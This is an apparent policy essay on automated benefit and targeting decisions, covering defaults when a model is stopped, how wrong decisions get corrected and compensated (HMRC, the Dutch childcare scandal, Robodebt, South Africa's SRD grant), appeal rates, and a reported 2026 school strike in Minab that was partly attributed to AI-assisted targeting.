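HMRC's new default spends public money on some people who have no right to it, but HMRC's own figures suggest that the cost is small. Child Benefit for one child is £27.05 a week. A month's notice would have meant four more weeks of payments to 9,300 ineligible claimants, costing about £1.0 million if each had one child or £1.7 million if each had two. That is about 2% to 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money.

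About 61% of the claimants suspended in the first rollout were eligible. By the earlier formula, continuing to pay was therefore the better default if delaying £1 to an eligible family did at least 64p worth of harm (0.39 ÷ 0.61). In the pilot only 39% were eligible, which raised the threshold to £1.59 using the exact counts. A few weeks' delay does little harm to a family with savings but serious harm to one that needs the money for food. Suspending first was therefore easier to defend in the pilot than in the rollout, and removing the payroll check weakened the case for it.

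Stopping the whole scheme cost more than giving a month's notice would have. When HMRC paused the scheme, it had yet to investigate roughly 14,000 matches. If 39% of those were ineligible one-child claims, the pause let about £150,000 a week go to ineligible claimants, or about £2.6 million by March. HMRC now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million it forecast in 2024. It has opened far fewer enquiries than it planned, which probably accounts for more of the shortfall than the month's notice does.

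The objection is stronger for new claims and large single payments. If fraudsters learn that an agency pays automatically whenever its data feed breaks, they will apply on those days. An agency can limit the loss by paying a small provisional amount or by setting a deadline for someone to decide. Paying for too long can also leave honest claimants owing more.

### What an agency should have ready

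Each kind of decision should have its own written default, which states how long it may last. The default also has to work when thousands of cases need it at once. HMRC's original default did not, because every suspension left another claimant needing to reach the same telephone lines and staff.

A few spare staff can greatly shorten the time it takes to clear a backlog. If the imaginary agency's referral team could decide 60 claims a day instead of 40, the ten-day fault would leave a backlog of 600, and the team would clear it in 15 working days instead of 40. At 30 minutes a claim, the extra 20 claims would take ten hours a day, little more than one caseworker's time. On ordinary days that caseworker could carry out random audits. If the agency can't find the staff it planned for, it should reassess the risks before going ahead, as the National Audit Office recommends to HMRC.

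Staff also have to practise working without the model. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. The agency could switch its model off for one day every three months. At 30 minutes a claim, the ten caseworkers who normally review scores could decide 160 claims by hand and the referral team 40, together half of the day's 400. The drill would show which claims can safely wait and whether newer staff know how to decide a claim without the model. HMRC's temporary staff learned a simplified payroll check within weeks after the trouble started, so a summer rehearsal might have shown that they could do it from the beginning.

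Finally, someone needs the authority to stop the model without first having to persuade others. Axios reports that San Francisco's mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the streets. The agency should name an official and a deputy, and set a threshold for stopping, such as 40 referrals in a day or a doubling in the rate of complaints. The share of closed cases that turn out to be mistakes is a poor trigger because eligible people tend to answer first, which makes the early share too high. At the end of October, only 19% of HMRC's closed cases concerned ineligible claimants, about half the eventual share.

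An official who expects blame for every false alarm will hesitate to stop the system, so stopping it has to do little harm. A good default limits the harm by letting claimants keep their payments while staff investigate. The same official should control the restart and begin with a small number of cases. HMRC's first limit, for example, was 50 enquiries a week, about 1% of its October peak.

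## Correcting wrong decisions and compensating people

Stopping a faulty model protects future claimants but does not help people an agency has already refused. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency stops a tenant's payment of €600 a month because a coding mistake raised her risk score. By the time it discovers the mistake eight months later, she has fallen behind on her rent, borrowed €3,000 at high interest and lost her flat.

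Correcting the code fixes the model but does nothing for the tenant. Reversing the decision restarts her payments and gives her €4,800 for the eight €600 payments she did not receive. She is still left with the interest, the cost of moving, a default on her credit record and no flat, and each of these needs its own remedy. A vehicle recall is simpler because most recalled cars have not hurt anyone and only need the repair.

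In engineering terms, restoring her payments is a rollback. The agency could also have rolled forward while it investigated, by making a provisional payment and freezing its debt claims. Compensation in the engineering sense had to happen before the wrong decision took effect, for example by having a second caseworker decide the case independently and override it. Damages are for harm that none of these measures prevented.

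### The steps and the records they need

| Step | What the agency does | What it must already have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Takes the model or rule out of use everywhere | A list of the offices and programs that use its output |
| Find | Lists everyone whose decision the fault could have changed | Each claim's inputs as they were at the time, the model version, the output and the final decision |
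| Decide again | Has a caseworker decide each claim afresh | The full file and the rules in force on that date |
| Tell | Explains the mistake and the new decision | Contact details, preferred language and copies of earlier letters |
| Correct elsewhere | Asks other bodies to change their records | A log of what the agency sent, to whom and when |
| Compensate | Pays for losses that arrears do not cover | Dates and amounts of every stopped payment, fee and debt collected |

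Suppose the coding mistake was in version 7 of the model, which the agency used for 54 working days. At 400 claims a day, that version scored 21,600 claims. Staff run the stored inputs through the corrected version, and 900 claims change from high risk to low risk. Caseworkers had refused 600 of these. If nobody recorded which version scored each claim, staff have to search all 100,000 of the year's claims. If nobody stored the inputs, staff can only use current records, in which a claimant who has since found a job may look ineligible for the months when she was unemployed.

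The 600 refusals are only candidates for correction, because a caseworker may have had another good reason to refuse. Someone has to decide each case again, preferably without seeing the old score. Staff also can't use the logs to find people the process discouraged from applying.

When an agency corrects a mistake, it can easily overlook the records held by other organizations. If it wrongly told a credit bureau that a tenant owed money, the bureau may have passed this on to a bank, so the bank's records may need correcting too. The agency must also correct the file it sends the bureau each month, or the next file will restore the false debt.

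At 100 kilobytes a claim, storing the inputs for 100,000 claims a year would take only 10 gigabytes. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping them, because an archive of people's incomes and illnesses is a risk. An agency can reduce that risk by limiting access and deleting each file once the time for challenging the decision has passed. But deleting files too early can make wrong decisions harder to correct. The EU AI Act requires institutions that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That minimum may be too short, since the wrong decisions in the Dutch and Australian scandals went back years.

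### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. For years it wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters and demanded the money back. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

An algorithm was only part of the cause of the Dutch child benefit scandal, although NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the scandal to it. From 2013 to 2020, a machine-learning model gave benefit applications a risk score, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores without being told why the model had flagged them. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of this input unlawful and discriminatory.

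The model therefore influenced whom officials investigated, but officials decided what happened next. They applied the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Separate teams investigated entire childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers without needing a risk score. Making the model perfectly fair would not have ended either practice.

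The official count of victims does not show how many parents the model affected, because a high risk score is not a ground for recognising a parent as a victim. The grounds are biased treatment, overly harsh application of the law, and a wrongful label of intent or gross negligence, according to a March 2026 letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior minister in charge of the recovery.

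The Dutch government promised victims of the childcare benefits affair at least €30,000 each. By July 2022, 55,443 parents had asked for a reassessment and 21,725 had received that sum, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefits affair recovery operation is ‘stuck’* (2022). By the end of 2025, the government had recognised as victims 43,753 of the roughly 69,500 parents who applied. The average payment after a full assessment was about €40,400, according to the finance ministry's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

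The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, or roughly €158,000 per recognised parent. That total covers much more than these payments, including €887 million of parents' debts and arrears that the government had taken over or cancelled by early 2024.

Parents who lost more than the standard payment covers can claim for further damage, such as lost income or a lost home. Over 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in total. In a July letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) wrote that the committee originally handling these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years. The government therefore moved parents to routes that mostly pay fixed amounts for each kind of harm.

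Even the faster routes are too slow. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation most parents choose was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675. At 300 a month, it would complete about 4,600 more by the end of 2027, compared with 10,400 at 675 a month. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that by October the government expected to miss its target of finishing financial compensation by the end of 2027, and that each extra year would cost about €200 million.

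Going to court has not ended the delays. By the end of 2025, judges had set the recovery organisation 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 (79%) of them. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that financial penalties for lateness no longer worked as an incentive.

#### A missing register of letters

Compensation in the recovery also depended on the tax office's record of its letters. The office had stopped or reduced many parents' benefits because they had apparently not answered its letters. When the government designed the compensation policy in 2020, officials believed this record was incomplete, and they could find copies only of letters sent since 2017. If a parent denied receiving a letter and officials had no copy of it, the officials accepted the parent's account.

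In the summer of 2024, the recovery organisation learned of a register of letters sent and replies received, which the benefits office was still using in its daily work. The records had existed throughout, but the people who needed them had not known where to look.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without good reason (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. The junior minister called the report incorrect and incomplete. She said the register shows that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent responded, and that a parent could be a victim on other grounds.

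Only a full reassessment of every case could settle the dispute, and she has ruled that out because it would put families through the uncertainty again. This is a reasonable choice after so long, but it means nobody will know how accurate the compensation was.

These payments cannot repair all the harm. Authorities took some of the victims' children into care, and correcting a parent's benefit does not give those children back the years they spent away from home. The government was still reporting on measures to support them in September 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026).

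### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, the welfare agency spread people's income from tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. If someone did not explain the difference, the agency treated it as a debt. The agency did this from July 2015 to November 2019.

The following example uses invented benefit rates. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits for the next 13. The agency averages her yearly income of A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, averaging reduces her calculated entitlement by A$450 a fortnight. The agency demands repayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

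The Robodebt software carried out the averaging as designed, so testing it would have found no coding mistake. The fault was in the averaging rule, which caused the same error in a huge number of cases. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them (Justice Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

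Some people appealed successfully, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The government also had legal advice that averaging was unlawful. But each tribunal decision cancelled only one person's debt, and the agency kept using averaging for everyone else.

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money it had collected through averaging, and it began paying in July. People did not have to appeal, because the agency had records of the debts and who had paid them.

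Compensating people for the consequences has taken far longer. A court approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021. A public inquiry then uncovered thousands of documents, which lawyers used to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. This led to a second settlement, approved by Beach on 23 June 2026, of up to A$475 million more for victims. He expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

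The second settlement combines quick standard payments with slower individual ones. Someone who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without providing evidence. Someone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Close relatives and partners of people who died can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result.

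People had to register for this money. Services Australia notified them by post, email, text message or its online portal, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered. That is less than a third of the 433,000 who received unlawful debts, though some may not have registered because their further losses were small.

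Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. AAP's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, and that some victims went without food or took their own lives.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. The state launched it in May 2020 and estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. Software checks each applicant's bank account and government database records. New regulations in 2022 allowed only online applications and, in many cases, treated the software's decision as final.

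The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The people who lost the grant may not all have been eligible, but some of the checks were unreliable. They could count any bank deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

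In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed. In *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, Damons (2026) reported in August 2026 that the Treasury had warned that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Damons also reported that the appeal judges questioned whether an online-only system excluded people without phones. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion a year, so the Treasury's figure must assume a larger grant or more recipients.

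Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. People whom the software wrongly rejected in 2022 have therefore waited more than four years to learn whether the checks were lawful.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, according to the campaigners who brought the case, the database checks wrongly exclude 33% of people and the state rejects 99% of appeals. These are one side's figures. But if a third of rejected applicants were eligible and those who appealed were typical, a sound appeals process would accept about 33 appeals in 100 rather than one. An appeal that mostly repeats the original database check would produce this kind of result because it would repeat the same errors.

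### How many wrong decisions do appeals correct?

Appeals correct a wrong decision only if the person appeals and wins. If a share *a* of wrongly treated people appeal and a share *w* of those who appeal win, appeals correct *a* × *w* of the wrong decisions. For example, if 20% of the imaginary agency's 1,000 wrongly treated claimants appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 160 decisions and leave 840 uncorrected.

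The best-known figures on appeals come from American health insurance, although they include decisions made without any model. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found that private insurers covering older people under the public Medicare programme fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

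Appeals reversed about 306,000 refusals, or 9.6% of the total. Nobody knows how many of the other refusals were wrong. The success rate of appeals may not apply to refusals that weren't appealed, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some may win only because they send a document that was missing the first time. If even a quarter of the 2.8 million unappealed refusals were wrong, there would be about 700,000 wrong refusals among them, more than twice as many as appeals reversed.

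A high success rate on appeal is a bad sign if few people appeal. A low rate is ambiguous, because the original decisions may be good or the appeals process may be unable to detect mistakes.

The Dutch recovery allows a rare comparison between appeals and automatic reconsideration. Every parent who applied got a quick check first, and nearly all then got a full assessment, even if the quick check had gone against them. Of these parents, 14,805 gained recognition only at the full assessment. Nearly 14,000 parents objected to a rejection after the full assessment, but by March 2026 only 92 had gained recognition by objecting.

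Automatic reconsideration found about 160 times as many people as individual objections did. This comparison somewhat understates how many people objections could find, because the full assessment had already found most of those who qualified and thousands of objections were still open. If NRC is right about the lenient policy, some of the 14,805 should not have qualified. Still, most of them probably would not have received anything if the government had waited for each parent to challenge the quick check.

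### When to correct everyone automatically

Once an agency knows that a fault affected a group, it can review everyone in that group without waiting for appeals, as HMRC eventually did with Child Benefit. A review like this reaches people who would never complain. The agency then has to choose between examining each case and paying the whole group.

Suppose a share *p* of the group is owed an amount *A*, and examining one case costs *R*. Paying everyone costs the agency less than examining every case if

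(1 − *p*) × *A* < *R*

If 60% of the group are owed money and a review costs €300, paying everyone is cheaper than reviewing each case when the payment is below €750. For a €100 payment, each review would cost three times as much as the payment itself. For a €30,000 payment, paying everyone would save €300 per person in review costs but overpay by an average of €12,000 per person. This calculation leaves out the harm of making people wait, which is a reason to set the limit somewhat higher.

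This helps explain why the two recoveries developed so differently. Australia could refund amounts already in its records, and its later standard payment is small enough to offer without asking for evidence. The Dutch offer of a flat €30,000 was simple and generous, but it was large enough that the government had to examine every applicant. A smaller immediate payment, followed by more for proven losses, might have reached people sooner.

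Automatic correction can also benefit people who broke the rules. NL Times' *benefits scandal* lists a November 2024 decision by the Dutch government to refund more than 10,000 students over discriminatory fraud checks. Some had probably claimed money they were not entitled to. But if an institution chose people for checks unlawfully and can no longer separate correct decisions from wrong ones, it is fairer for the institution to bear the cost than the people it wronged.

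### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, reported that at least 123 of them were children.

According to those officials, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and excessive reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Erfan's (2026) summary of the report, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, has a headline that goes further than the findings, in which AI is one cause among several. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* identifies the AI system as Maven, made by the American software company Palantir.

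Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

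The Pentagon has published very little that could settle the matter. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

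The claim that AI contributed rests on unnamed officials' accounts of a document the public cannot read. Old images could also have misled an analyst working without software. If Bloomberg's account is right, the fault was at least partly in the data, the error was treating the site as a valid target, and the failure was the strike. A reviewer checking the target against the same old images would have had little chance of catching the error.

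The number of targets also affects how long reviewers can spend on each one. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. For example, 50 reviewers working 12 hours each could spend 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. If software tripled the number of targets and the staff stayed the same, they would have 12 minutes for each. Planners may have prepared many of the actual targets months earlier, so outsiders can't calculate how long reviewers had.

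### Safeguards before an irreversible decision

An agency that wrongly suspends a benefit can reduce the harm by correcting the decision quickly. When a wrong decision causes a death, a faster investigation can only protect people affected by later decisions. Appeals, refunds and damages can't prevent the death, so if a decision could cause one, every safeguard has to work before the decision takes effect.

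Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed strikes have the wrong target. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss two of them. A second reviewer with independent evidence, such as a new image or a report from someone on the ground, might catch 80% of the rest and bring the expected number down to 0.4. If the second reviewer looks at the same old image, the number may stay at two. Automatically rejecting images older than a set limit also helps, as does making "do not strike" the default when evidence is missing.

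Military planners can object that waiting also leads to deaths. This objection is strong when a missile launcher is about to fire, but much weaker when the target is a building, which will still be there after someone takes a new photograph.

Civil institutions also make decisions they cannot undo, such as deporting someone or taking a child into care. Canada's directive requires a person to make such decisions, but that person may still miss a model's mistake. Institutions can often give themselves more time by waiting before they act on a decision. The imaginary agency could give the tenant notice, as HMRC now does, and keep paying until she has had a chance to appeal. An immigration office can likewise delay a deportation until a judge has ruled.
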